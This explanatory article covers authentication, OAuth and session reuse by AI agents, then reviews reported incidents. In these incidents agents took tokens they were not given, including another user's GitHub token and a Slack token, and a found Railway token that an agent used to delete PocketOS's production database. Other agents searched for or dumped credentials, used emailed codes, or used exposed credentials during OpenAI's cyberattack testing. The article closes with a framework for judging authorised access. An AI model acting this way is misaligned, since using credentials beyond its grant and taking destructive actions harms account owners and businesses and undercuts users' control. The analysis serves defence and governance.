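# AI agents and credentials they were not explicitly given: session reuse and the limits of authorised access

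## How does an AI agent come to hold a login that nobody gave it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending an email or running a command, and other software carries them out. To work for a person, an agent usually needs access to that person's online accounts. Sometimes the person grants this access explicitly. Often, though, the agent runs on a computer or in a browser where the person is already logged in to a mailbox, a code repository or a cloud account. The agent can then use those logins just as the person can, even though nobody gave it a password and quite possibly nobody considered whether it should have access.

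Computer security separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines what that party may do. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), frames the service's problem as whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this time. Authentication can identify both the software and the human it works for, but it doesn't establish whether the human intended to delegate the action. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. Most of the difficulty with agents and logins arises because it is much harder for a service to check what the person wanted than to check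 a credential.

### What a login leaves behind

A credential is anything that proves to a service who is asking, such as a password, key, token, cookie or one-time code. People type passwords fairly rarely because a login opens a session, during which the service accepts requests without asking for the login again. Under the current digital identity guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, a session depends on possession of a secret that the service issues at login. On the web, that secret is usually in a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser stores and sends back with each request. NIST's *Session Management*, a set of notes on an earlier edition of the guideline, calls cookies by far the most common mechanism. The cookie commonly holds only an identifier, which the server uses to look up the details of the session.

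How long the secret keeps working depends on the service. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the technical standard for cookies, suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier. NIST is stricter and advises that such secrets should not survive a restart of the application or device. Where services set lifetimes closer to Barth's figure, an ordinary browser holds working logins for days after its owner last typed a password. Session reuse means that an agent acts through a login that its user has already made and that is still valid.

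### One OAuth login, step by step

Cookies serve a person using a browser. When a separate application needed access to someone's account, the person used to give it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists several problems with this practice. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The owner could not revoke one application's access without changing the password, which revoked access for all of them, and a break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

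OAuth, the standard Hardt edited, instead gives the application its own token. In his example, a printing service needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in with a server the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for the photos. The recorded permission behind the token is called an OAuth grant, and its scopes are labels for the kinds of operation it allows.

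Suppose a user wants an AI assistant to read her calendar. The most common version of the sequence uses an authorisation code and works as follows.

1. The assistant sends the user's browser to the calendar provider's authorisation server. The request carries the assistant's identifier, the scopes it wants, a return address, and a value that must come back unchanged, as a guard against forged requests.
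2. The authorisation server establishes who the user is and shows a consent screen. Hardt advises that the server tell her which application is asking, for what scope and for how long, and he leaves it to her to approve or refuse.
3. If she approves, the server sends her browser back to the assistant with an authorisation code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum life of ten minutes. If the code turns up a second time, the server must refuse it and should cancel any tokens that it has already issued on the strength of it.
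4. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorisation server, with the same return address as before. It also proves its own identity if it can keep a secret, which an application installed on a user's own computer generally cannot.
5. The server checks all this and returns an access token and, at its discretion, a refresh token.

The assistant never receives the user's password, and the access token never passes through her browser. The assistant then attaches the access token to each request, and the calendar service must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request. The service returns one error for an expired or revoked token and a different error for a token whose scope is too narrow.

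Scopes are fairly crude labels defined by the authorisation server. The server may grant less than the application requested, provided that it reports the difference. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the companion standard on bearer tokens, note that scope values are for programs to read and are not meant for display to users. Each service therefore writes its own description of a scope for the consent screen.

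Jones and Hardt advise services to issue access tokens that last an hour or less. One approval from the user can still give an application access for a long time, because the refresh token lets it obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. Hardt describes refresh tokens as typically long-lasting.

Ending the access takes a separate step. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a way for an application to notify the server that it no longer needs a token, for instance when the user logs out or uninstalls the application. Users may also withdraw a grant themselves. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server can't revoke access tokens, those already issued work until they expire. If nobody revokes a grant, it can remain valid without the user's knowledge, which is one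 way an agent can have access that nobody remembers giving.

### Why the service cannot tell who is driving

The access tokens that Jones and Hardt describe are bearer tokens. Anyone who holds one can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving that they hold a matching cryptographic key. Hardt also mentions a token type in which the application signs parts of each request with a key. For tokens in general, he states that the core standard gives the service no way to confirm that the program presenting a token is the one to which the authorisation server issued it.

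Session cookies behave the same way. Barth recommends that servers encrypt and sign the contents of cookies, but notes that neither measure stops someone from moving a cookie to another browser or replaying it later. The signature shows that the server made the cookie, but not who holds it now.

An agent that runs inside the user's own browser can use her login without copying the cookie. Its requests come from the same browser on the same machine and carry the same cookie as hers. The speed or pattern of the clicks might suggest that software is at work, but the cookie does not distinguish the agent from the user. South observes that agents often act indistinguishably from their users and that this leaves gaps in accountability. When the service can identify only the user, the arrangement is called impersonation. Delegation requires tokens that separately identify the user and the agent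 acting for her, so that the service can recognise both.

The consent screen has the same weakness. Hardt presents it as a convenience that a user with an active session on the authorisation server may not need to log in again. If the server accepts that session without asking for fresh proof, a program operating the browser can presumably press "approve" too, since none of the five steps above establishes that a human read the screen.

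An earlier edition of the NIST guideline, reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Session Management*, warned services not to treat an access token as a sign that the user is present, because the token may stay valid long after she has left. The concern then was software that continued a routine job in her absence, but an AI agent also decides what to do next while she is away.

### Ambient authority

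Ambient authority is access that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone having granted it for the task. Similarly, a plumber let into a house to mend the boiler can also open the fridge, the desk drawers and the back door because he is inside.

Barth classes cookies as a form of ambient authority and explains that they are dangerous because they separate the web address, which designates what a request is for, from the cookie, which authorises it. The browser attaches the cookie no matter who caused the request, so a hostile web page can supply an address and the server will act as though the user had asked. Security engineers call a program in the browser's position a confused deputy, because it uses one party's authority for another party's purpose.

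Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email steers the agent, as a variant of the confused deputy, because the agent follows untrusted text using the user's authority. An agent can also become a confused deputy without an attacker. During an ordinary task, it chooses addresses and commands itself, and its environment supplies the authority for whichever ones it chooses.

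### Four routes to an account

Agents reach accounts by four main routes, which differ in how much access comes along and in what the service can record.

| Route | What the agent works through | What bounds the access | What the service can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process on the user's computer | Command-line tools with a saved login | The user's rights on the computer and the permissions of the saved login | The user, by way of the tool |
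| The user's signed-in browser | Session cookies | Whatever the user can do on the site | The user |
| Connector that the user approved | An OAuth grant | The scopes of the grant | The connecting application, if the service records it |
| The agent's own account | A credential issued for the agent | The permissions of that account | The agent, unless several agents share the credential |

An operating system ordinarily gives a program the rights of whoever started it, so a coding agent that a developer launches on her own machine runs with her rights. She has already logged in to command-line tools (programs that take typed instructions) for managing code or cloud servers, and those tools keep her login for later use. When the agent runs one of them, the tool attaches the login, so the agent can use the credential without seeing it. The agent can usually also read any file the developer can,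 and one of those files may contain a working key that somebody left there for another purpose. Such a key is a found credential, meaning one that the agent comes across and that nobody gave it for the task. Developers have documented agents using found credentials.

This route is broad partly because of how people set agents up. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely adopted standard for connecting language models to outside data and software. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Bühler and others showing that MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, often run with broad access to their host machines.

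In the browser, the agent clicks and types on pages designed for people. Scopes belong to the interfaces that services provide for programs, and South warns that agents which control a screen directly bypass all the authorisation controls attached to those interfaces. A user who asks an agent to look up a delivery date in her shop account also enables it to place an order or change the address, unless the site asks for the password again before a sensitive step. This is close to the situation that OAuth was meant to end, and the only improvement is that the agent need not learn her password. She cannot confine the agent to part of the account or to a fixed period, and if the site offers no other control, she can cut it off only by ending her own session.

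A connector is a link between an agent and a service that the user approves through an OAuth sequence like the one above. South regards this consent flow as the main way for consumers to grant agents authority. Cloudflare (2026), whose products include a login gate for other firms' internal applications, now offers a version of this flow for agents and other programs that are not browsers. The agent opens the user's browser, the user logs in with her usual identity provider, and the agent receives an access token for its later requests. Previously, according to Cloudflare's documentation, such programs were redirected to a login page that they could not complete. The gate applies the same policies as it would to a browser login, and the documentation says that the application behind it "sees no difference". The application may therefore be unable to tell the agent from the user, even though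 the user knowingly approved the access by a proper route.

When an agent logs in to an MCP server, that server often has to make its own request to another service, such as a sales database. South reports that MCP has not fully standardised how the server should authenticate to that service, and that developers often rely on custom arrangements. The scopes that the user saw on the consent screen govern the agent's access to the MCP server, but whether they also limit the server's access to the other service depends on what the developer built.

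The last route gives the agent an account of its own. Hardt's standard provides for this with client credentials, which let a program authenticate as itself and act on its own behalf or under an authorisation arranged beforehand. The service can then record the agent by name, and an administrator can close its account without locking anyone else out. Organisations have plenty of experience with accounts for software. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human one. But few organisations seem to extend this practice to agents. The paper also cites a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are credentials that several programs use. Others let agents inherit the credentials of human staff. A shared key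 loses much of the benefit of a separate account, because the records show that the key was used but not which agent used it.

### Consent to a program that has not yet decided what to do

A user who sees an OAuth consent screen has to judge an application in advance. This works well for the printing service. She knows what a printing service does with photos, and she can learn most of what she needs to know from the company's name and the words "view your photos". Programmers settled the application's behaviour before she saw the screen.

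The scope of a grant sets only the outer limit of what an agent may do. A grant to read and send mail covers the reply the user asked for, but also a message to everyone in her address book. South contrasts the click on a button, which is a clear and auditable grant of intent, with the instructions people give agents, such as a forwarded email thread with a sentence of explanation, or a scanned invoice with a voice command. The agent has to work out from these how much authority the user meant to give. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

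Conventional applications have also requested broader scopes than they needed, and users have approved them. South judges that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays within a single trust domain, such as one company's internal tools, and acts while its user waits for the result. They may fall short when an agent crosses domains, keeps working after the user has stopped waiting, or acts with a high degree of autonomy. The problem grows as tasks become more open-ended. If nobody can predict which services an agent will use, the user can either approve wide scopes at the outset, which violates least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, or approve each step as it arises. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents become more common, and to start approving them by reflex.

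Surapani and colleagues propose authorising each action when the agent is about to call a particular tool with particular contents, rather than relying on one broad credential granted at the start. This gives people at least something definite to judge, but they still have to judge each call or write a rule good enough to replace their judgement.

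## What have agents done with credentials they were not given?

In most of the documented cases, an agent is doing ordinary work when it finds that it lacks a login or a tool, or its login stops working. Instead of asking somebody, as an employee probably would, the agent searches the computer for another way in.

Few such cases have been reported publicly, and many of the reports come from companies writing about their own models or products. The reports show that agents do these things and, in one instance, how this harmed a business, but not how common the behaviour is.

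### Another user's GitHub token

Two of the cases come from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model developed by Anthropic that can work as a coding agent. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Before the model's release in February 2026, Anthropic's staff used unfinished versions of it, mostly for everyday engineering, and the company asked them to report anything concerning or surprising.

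One user asked the model to make a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model had no GitHub login, so it couldn't make one, but it could have asked the user to log in. According to Anthropic, it instead went searching, found a personal access token that somebody had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. GitHub users create these tokens so that programs can act for them without their passwords. This one belonged to a different user, and Anthropic states that the model knew this.

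The model's awareness matters because the same behaviour could otherwise be seen as a mistake. An agent that finds an unlabelled token might reasonably assume it belongs to its user. Anthropic rules out this explanation here but does not reproduce the model's reasoning, so readers have to rely on the company's interpretation of it.

Anthropic does not mention any harm, or say whether the pull request went through, what else the token gave access to, or whether anyone told its owner. A personal access token identifies the person who created it, so GitHub presumably recorded the agent's actions under the owner's name, even though she had no part in the task and had not chosen to let an agent act for her.

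### A message from the user's own Slack account

In the other case, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base to complete its task, but nobody had given it a tool for that. It found a Slack authorisation token on the computer where it was running, then used a general-purpose command-line program to message a Slack bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. It sent the message from the user's account in a public channel, which any member of the organisation can usually open.

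This case is harder to judge than the GitHub one. Anthropic notes that the model's broad permissions on that computer were intentional. The user could presumably have asked the bot the same question herself, and the answer would have helped with work she wanted done. On a generous reading, anyone who gives an agent broad access to a computer accepts that it will use whatever is available there.

But permission to run programs on a computer is different from permission to speak as its owner. The Slack token was left over from an earlier login or installation, and it gave the agent ambient authority over an account that the task had not involved. Colleagues who saw the message had no reason to think anyone but the user had written it. A question to a bot is trivial, but if the token allowed posting in channels generally, the agent could have posted an announcement or a complaint the same way.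 Anthropic lists the incident among those in which the model "acted irresponsibly in acquiring authentication tokens", so the company did not treat the broad permissions as authorising what the agent did.

The pilot produced hundreds of observations, of which Anthropic describes only a handful. To look for problems that staff had not reported, Anthropic also ran an automated monitor over roughly 10% of the model's actions in its coding product, Claude Code, and used another model to help analyse what the monitor flagged. It found further "occasional incidents" of the same sort, including the model aggressively acquiring tokens and using overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed. Anthropic does not say how many incidents involved tokens. It still judged the model about as trustworthy as its predecessor in internal use, and it changed Claude Code to restrain the behaviour.

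In another case from the pilot, the model used a feature of an internal tool in a way the tool clearly did not support. To do so, it had to switch on a setting whose name included a warning that anyone using it for anything other than its intended purpose would be fired. No credential was involved, but a note beside a token asking people to leave it alone might be just as ineffective.

### Searching for a token that works

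Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes several more cases. Auto mode is a feature that checks an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic took the cases from an internal log of agent misbehaviour and adapted them for publication, so the details may differ from what happened.

In one, an agent met a login error partway through a task. It began systematically searching environment variables and configuration files for alternative API tokens, without asking for permission to try another login. Environment variables are named values that the operating system passes to programs when they start, and developers often use them to supply keys and passwords. Anthropic doesn't say what the task was, who owned any tokens in those places, or whether the agent found or used one. The article gives the case as an example of what the new feature would block, because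 the other tokens might exist for a different task.

Part of this search would be normal. A developer whose login fails will usually check whether the expected key is present and correctly spelled, and an agent that did the same would only be debugging. The search becomes a problem when the agent looks for any credential that works instead of the one that belongs to the task. Anthropic tries to draw roughly this line in its rules for the feature, which block scanning credential stores for usable tokens but make an exception for standard ways of obtaining a credential. However, the two kinds of search could look much the same for several steps in a list of the files the agent opened.

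The log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster, which put a second copy of the credential in a place the engineer had not chosen. Anthropic mentions the case in a single clause and does not describe the task, the obstacle or the consequences. The agent may have needed the token to access code on GitHub for a job on the cluster.

Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, in which an agent trying to finish its task takes a step beyond what the user approved or would approve. Anthropic's example is an agent that uses a credential it happened to find. The company says such actions are tricky to catch because no hostile reasoning precedes them, and each looks like sensible problem-solving that went beyond what the user authorised.

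### The PocketOS database

Unlike Anthropic's token cases, the PocketOS case includes reported damage. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking, and it kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted that database, according to *Railway API*, a page in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and reportedly ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as in the system card.

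The fullest account of the task comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who described the incident in a post on X. According to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), which relays his account, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the live system that developers use for trials, when it ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a Railway token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

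Crane's company had created that token only to add and remove the web addresses of its services. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, Crane says he did not know the token could also delete storage, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms Crane's central claim that the agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, meaning one that held live data. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers. Crane and Railway had some reason to tell the story differently, since he was publicly blaming the hosting company and it had an interest in pointing to the agent, so their agreement on where the token came from is some evidence that they are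 right. Only Crane has said that the file was unrelated to the task.

The deletion took one request and, by Crane's count, nine seconds. Railway's API checked the token and carried out the command, as it would have for a deployment script. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but there was no such period for commands sent through the API. Abdelwahab does not suggest that the agent chose the API because it had the weaker safeguard.

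By Saturday morning, car rental operators were at their lots without booking records. NDTV reports that staff began rebuilding the reservations from payment logs, calendar entries and confirmation emails. The most recent full backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

Railway recovered the data. Crane had written that the backups vanished along with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made them look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. Early reports of permanent loss were therefore wrong, but PocketOS and its customers did face days of disruption.

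Much of the press coverage focused on what the agent wrote when Crane asked it to explain itself. In the text that Financial Express quotes, the agent says that it broke its rules, and that it guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and did not check. This is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, because a language model asked angrily about a disaster tends to produce an apology that fits the known facts, whether or not it accurately explains the action. The quoted rule covers destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and would not obviously apply to a request to a hosting company. The quoted passages treat the deletion as the only offence and do not mention taking a token from an unrelated file.

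Crane also blamed the way Railway issued tokens, and Abdelwahab largely concedes the point. He writes that narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious, and the easiest path produced one with more access than the work required. A developer had left a powerful credential in a file without knowing how much access it gave, and the agent then used it in a way nobody had foreseen.

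Railway has since changed its API so that deletions made through it can also be undone for 48 hours. That would have spared PocketOS most of its trouble, but an agent could still find an account-wide token and use it for something else, such as changing settings or reading customers' data.

### A file with more secrets than the task needed

An agent can also expose a credential without logging in with it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two incidents reported by NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product, AI Scout, detected them. The article doesn't name the companies or assistants involved, and it includes no independent check of NordLayer's account. NordLayer has an interest in showing that businesses need to monitor their agents. Still, both stories are plausible and specific enough to be instructive.

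In the first incident, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's written instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service, so it had been given that token for the task. The same file also contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service, none of which the review required.

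The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service. Most agents work this way. A program on the user's computer gathers text and sends it to a model on somebody else's servers. When an agent reads a password, the password is normally sent to those servers too, even if the agent has no use for it.

Later the assistant worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the configuration file. It retrieved every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords and credentials. It then output a warning that secrets had leaked into the session, with sound advice to replace them. TechRadar does not report any misuse of the credentials, but the company still needed to treat all of them as compromised.

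Responsibility for this incident is mixed. Vakaris Noreika, a cybersecurity expert at NordLayer, told the outlet that engineers frequently instruct assistants to fetch credentials directly. Here the instructions pointed to a file in which someone had mixed one necessary token with several dangerous ones, and the assistant followed them. It is harder to excuse the assistant for retrieving all the environment variables when it was looking for a single token. This closely resembles the search in Anthropic's log.

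In the second NordLayer incident, an employee wanted an assistant to retrieve information from Confluence, where companies keep internal documents. The company had connected the assistant to Confluence through the Model Context Protocol, but that connection appeared to block the pages the employee needed. The employee asked whether creating an API token would offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

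TechRadar describes this as an agent getting round its employer's restrictions, but also reports that the employee proposed the workaround and the assistant went along with it. It is unclear from the article whether the token came from the employee's own Confluence account. If it did, the assistant probably reached nothing that the employee could not have opened in a browser. The employee wanted the assistant to have this access, but may not have been entitled to give it.

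That depends on why the connection blocked the pages. If the security team had decided that no AI service should receive those documents, using the token bypassed that decision, but if the connection was merely incomplete, the employee harmlessly worked around a technical fault. TechRadar writes only that the connection "appeared to prevent" access. An agent could seldom tell which was true. Noreika says that agents do not know a company's rules, because nobody trained them as employees, and do not retain rules from one session to the next.

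### Codes that arrive in the mailbox

In the cases so far, the credentials were already there for the agent to find, except perhaps the Confluence token. An agent with access to someone's messages can also create a new credential.

Libero's *L'assistente AI Instinct e i rischi strutturali per la privacy degli utenti*, an Italian news article, reports that in documented tests the personal assistant Instinct took temporary verification codes from incoming messages, on its own initiative, to complete registrations on other sites. Instinct is made by Spear Street Technology and is available only to invited testers. Users text it, and it books travel, manages their inboxes and schedules appointments. According to SC Media's summary of a TechCrunch report, it connects to users' email, messaging and calendars and can draw on audio, location and screen contents.

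Services send one-time codes to check that the person logging in or signing up controls a certain mailbox or phone. An agent that can read the mailbox can pass this check, and it can trigger a code itself by entering the user's address on a site. Permission to read email therefore gives the agent access to any account that requires only a code sent to that address. Users who let an assistant sort their mail may well not have this access in mind.

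How objectionable this is depends on what the user asked for. Someone who tells an assistant to book a table through a website that requires registration has arguably agreed to the registration, and might be annoyed if the assistant stopped to ask for the code, but has agreed to much less if they only asked which restaurants were open. Libero doesn't give the testers' names or instructions, and mentions no harm from the registrations. It also reports that the software sent emails without asking for confirmation, which suggests that the failure to get consent for individual steps wasn't limited to registrations.

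An agent can get into an account by entering a code or by reusing an open session, and the results look alike to the user. Entering a code leaves a message in the mailbox and, usually, a new login in the service's records, whereas reusing a session requires neither. If the user later asks the agent how it got in, its answer is generated text, as it was at PocketOS, and may be wrong, so the evidence to check is the mailbox and the service's records.

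Revoking an agent's access to an inbox may not delete the emails it has already copied. Libero reports that after a user revoked Instinct's access to Gmail, security experts found emails still stored in readable form on the company's servers. The one-time codes in those emails would have expired long before, but people also receive passwords and account details by email, and those can remain valid for years.

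### Exposed credentials at four outside services

In all of these cases, the credentials belonged to the person the agent was working for, to another user of the same systems, or to the company. The last case involves the accounts of people with no reported connection to the task.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that during an internal test, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On July 28, while investigating, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had also found and used publicly exposed credentials for accounts at other services. It counted four accounts at four services connected to the Hugging Face incident, and "a few accounts" more in other evaluations, about which it gave no details.

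OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. It had reduced their tendency to refuse such requests and had left off the filters that normally block them. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, so the models should not have been able to reach any outside account, and nobody had asked them to use these four accounts.

OpenAI describes in general terms what the models did with each account. They used one to relay outgoing traffic and stage their work, and another to store data. They opened the other two without changing anything, and OpenAI says neither played a part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company says it has seen no evidence of wider effects on the four providers or on other accounts there.

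A publicly exposed credential is one left where strangers can read it, for example in published code. OpenAI does not say where these were. Exposure makes a credential easy to find, but it doesn't mean the owner has given others permission to use it. Traffic that passed through the first two accounts, or data stored there, could also have made the account holders look responsible for an intrusion, and they may have had to pay for the use.

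Press reports also identify one victim, though their accounts of the breach differ. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, said OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) carried a statement that the weakness was in a Modal customer's code and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. Gulf News' *Experimental AI agent used exposed credentials to access additional online accounts*, citing Reuters, also attributes the fault to a customer, whose endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) was open to the public.

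OpenAI has not named the four services, so it is unclear whether the Modal customer's account is among them. If it is, "publicly exposed credentials" is an awkward description, because exploiting a flaw in a program is different from using a password left in view. The flaw may have exposed a credential that the models then used, but the published statements do not make this clear.

Gulf News attributes the behaviour to a single research prototype that does not represent OpenAI's public products, but OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI does not specify which of them used the four accounts. All of the models were running with weakened safeguards on a task that called for attacks, so the incident is poor evidence of how an assistant would behave on everyday tasks. It does show that models can find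 working credentials on the open internet without a person pointing them out, and use them across several services.

OpenAI shut down the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The company later published a longer technical report on the incident, with plans for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. In its July update, OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the four services but did not mention telling the account holders.

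## How does reusing a session differ from bypassing authentication?

When an agent reuses a session, the login check works normally because the service receives a valid credential. When an agent bypasses authentication, it gets in without a valid credential, either because the check has a flaw or because another route avoids it. Unlike a bypass, session reuse usually doesn't reveal a fault the service can repair, and whether the agent did anything wrong depends on who gave permission and what it covered.

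Developers sometimes use the word "bypass" for reusing a session as well as for avoiding authentication. Anthropic, for instance, built tests in which a model could take credentials "to bypass an authentication wall", although a model that presents a working credential passes the authentication check. The word covers several different acts, and the people affected need to respond to them differently.

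### Five kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Session reuse | Acts through a login that its user has already made and that is still valid | Reading a page in the user's signed-in browser |
| Repurposed credential | Logs in with a credential that its user stored for some other purpose | The Railway token at PocketOS |
| Another person's credential | Logs in with a credential that belongs to somebody else | The GitHub token at Anthropic |
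| New credential | Creates a login or token in its user's name | Registrations that Instinct completed with emailed codes |
| Authentication bypass | Gets in without any valid credential, by defeating or avoiding the login check | Exploiting a flaw in a login page |

Reusing a session is not sharply distinct from repurposing a credential, since the user also had some purpose in mind when she logged in. One practical difference is whether the agent works through the program where she logged in or takes the secret out of storage and presents it another way. By that standard, the model in the Slack case at Anthropic repurposed a credential, because it sent the user's token with a general-purpose command-line program.

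Whose credential the agent uses matters more than what form the credential takes. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, the legal scholar Kerr (2016) imagines someone who intercepts another person's login cookie and loads it into his own browser. Kerr argues that the cookie acts as a temporary password, so using it is no different from typing the owner's permanent one. The intruder is using another person's credential, even though the session was already open. An agent in its user's own browser sends the same sort of cookie, but it acts for the person the cookie identifies.

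Kerr counts both using a stolen credential and exploiting a security flaw as bypassing authentication, because in both cases the owner never agreed to let the person in. He compares a password to a physical key, guessing one to picking the lock, and exploiting a flaw to climbing in through a window or chimney. This grouping suits his purpose of deciding what computer trespass laws should punish. Someone cleaning up after an agent needs to distinguish the two methods, because the owner of a stolen token can cancel it, but anyone can exploit a flaw until the service fixes it.

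All five kinds of access apply only where there is a login. Many websites are open to anyone, and Kerr regards most obstacles on such sites, such as blocking a visitor's network address, as speed bumps that don't make a visit unauthorised. He puts CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from software, in the same group because they show every visitor the code to type in, though he calls this a close case. An agent that solves a CAPTCHA ignores a fairly clear sign that the site's owner doesn't want automated visitors, but on Kerr's view it hasn't bypassed authentication.

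### Four tests that can disagree

The kind of access doesn't settle whether the agent had permission. Four questions help with that:

1. Did the service accept a valid credential?
2. Did the credential's holder, the person to whom the service issued it, permit this use?
3. Did the service, or whoever owns the account, permit an agent to use it?
4. Did anyone forbid it?

A service's logs can usually show whether it accepted a valid credential, but they contain little about what people wanted or said, which is what the other questions are about. Grimmelmann argues in the *George Washington Law Review* that authorisation depends on what a computer's owner allows, not on what a user does. If he is right, a valid credential is only evidence that somebody consented to something.

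The holder of a credential often does not own the account. An employee may be happy for an agent to use her work login even though her employer, which controls the account, is not. Surapani and colleagues write that a user may request an action that the organisation running the agent prohibits, and that the organisation may provide tools that a particular user has no right to use.

In the GitHub case, the service accepted the token, but the token's holder had not agreed to its use. In the Confluence case, the employee wanted the assistant to have access, but the company may not have. Kerr argues that a person's authority to use a system ends when its owner tells them to stay out, even if their account is still open and their password still works. The answers to the first and fourth tests are then both yes.

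A company may hire a security tester to try to get into its systems without a password. If he succeeds, he has bypassed authentication with the permission of everyone entitled to give it. Whether someone bypassed authentication or used a valid credential therefore doesn't settle whether the access was right.

The third and fourth tests differ when a company has never considered agents, because it has then neither permitted nor forbidden them. Much of what agents do with their users' logins probably falls into this category, and the two sides of the argument about implied permission disagree about how to treat it.

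A step can help with the task without being authorised, so helpfulness is not one of the four tests. Looking for another token after a failed login may help a great deal, but that doesn't give the agent the right to use the token. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make this point about a system that checks whether each action contributes to the user's task, noting that the check measures relevance and does not grant authority. An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do something unrelated to, or even contrary to, what the user asked, as Muruaga (2026) notes in *Bounded Agents*.

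### A sales figure and three logins

Suppose an employee asks an agent on her work laptop to find last month's sales figure for one region and post it to the team. Her browser is signed in to the company's customer database, where she often looks up such figures. A file on the laptop contains a deployment key, a credential that programs use to publish new versions of software. The company issued it to her for another project, but it also gives access to storage that holds a nightly copy of the database. A second file contains a token for the team's chat service, which a colleague left there while helping her fix a problem. She is not signed in to the chat service on this laptop. Her company has no rule about agents, and the database vendor's terms forbid attempts to defeat its security.

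The agent could try any of the five kinds of access. It could get the figure from the browser or with the deployment key, and post it with the colleague's token. It could also create a new token on the database's settings page or look for a flaw in the login page.

| Step | Did the service accept a valid credential? | Did its holder permit this use? | Did the service or account owner permit an agent? | Did anyone forbid it? |
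|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the figure in her signed-in browser | Yes | Yes, by asking for the figure | Neither has said | No |
| Read the copy with the deployment key | Yes | Probably not, as she holds it for another project | No, the company issued it for publishing software | Not in words |
| Post with the colleague's token | Yes | No | Neither has said | Not in words |
| Create a new database token in her name | Yes, once the token exists | Doubtful, as she asked for one figure | Neither has said | No |
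| Exploit a flaw in the login page | No | No credential, so no holder | No | Yes, the vendor |

Four of the five steps pass the first test, so that test barely distinguishes them. Using the browser session is the most defensible step, although some doubt remains because the company hasn't said whether AI tools may access customer data. If the company had barred them from doing so, the same clicks in the same browser would break its rule, and the employee couldn't waive it by asking for the figure.

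The deployment key is a more interesting case because the agent uses it to get the same number, which the employee was entitled to see. Zhou and Zhang explain that different routes to a goal may use different resources and have different effects, so permission for one route need not cover another, and finishing the task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. The agent would also be handling a credential that can publish software when it only needed to read one number. The database's own records might not show that someone had looked at customer data, because the agent had read a copy.

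Posting with the colleague's token would put the message under his name. Even if the agent asked him first and he agreed, his consent might not be enough. Kerr proposes that someone may use another person's login only within the scope of agency, meaning while acting on the holder's behalf. If holders could share their access freely, the system's owner would lose the power to decide who gets in. Here the agent would be posting the employee's message, so it would be acting for the employee rather than the colleague.

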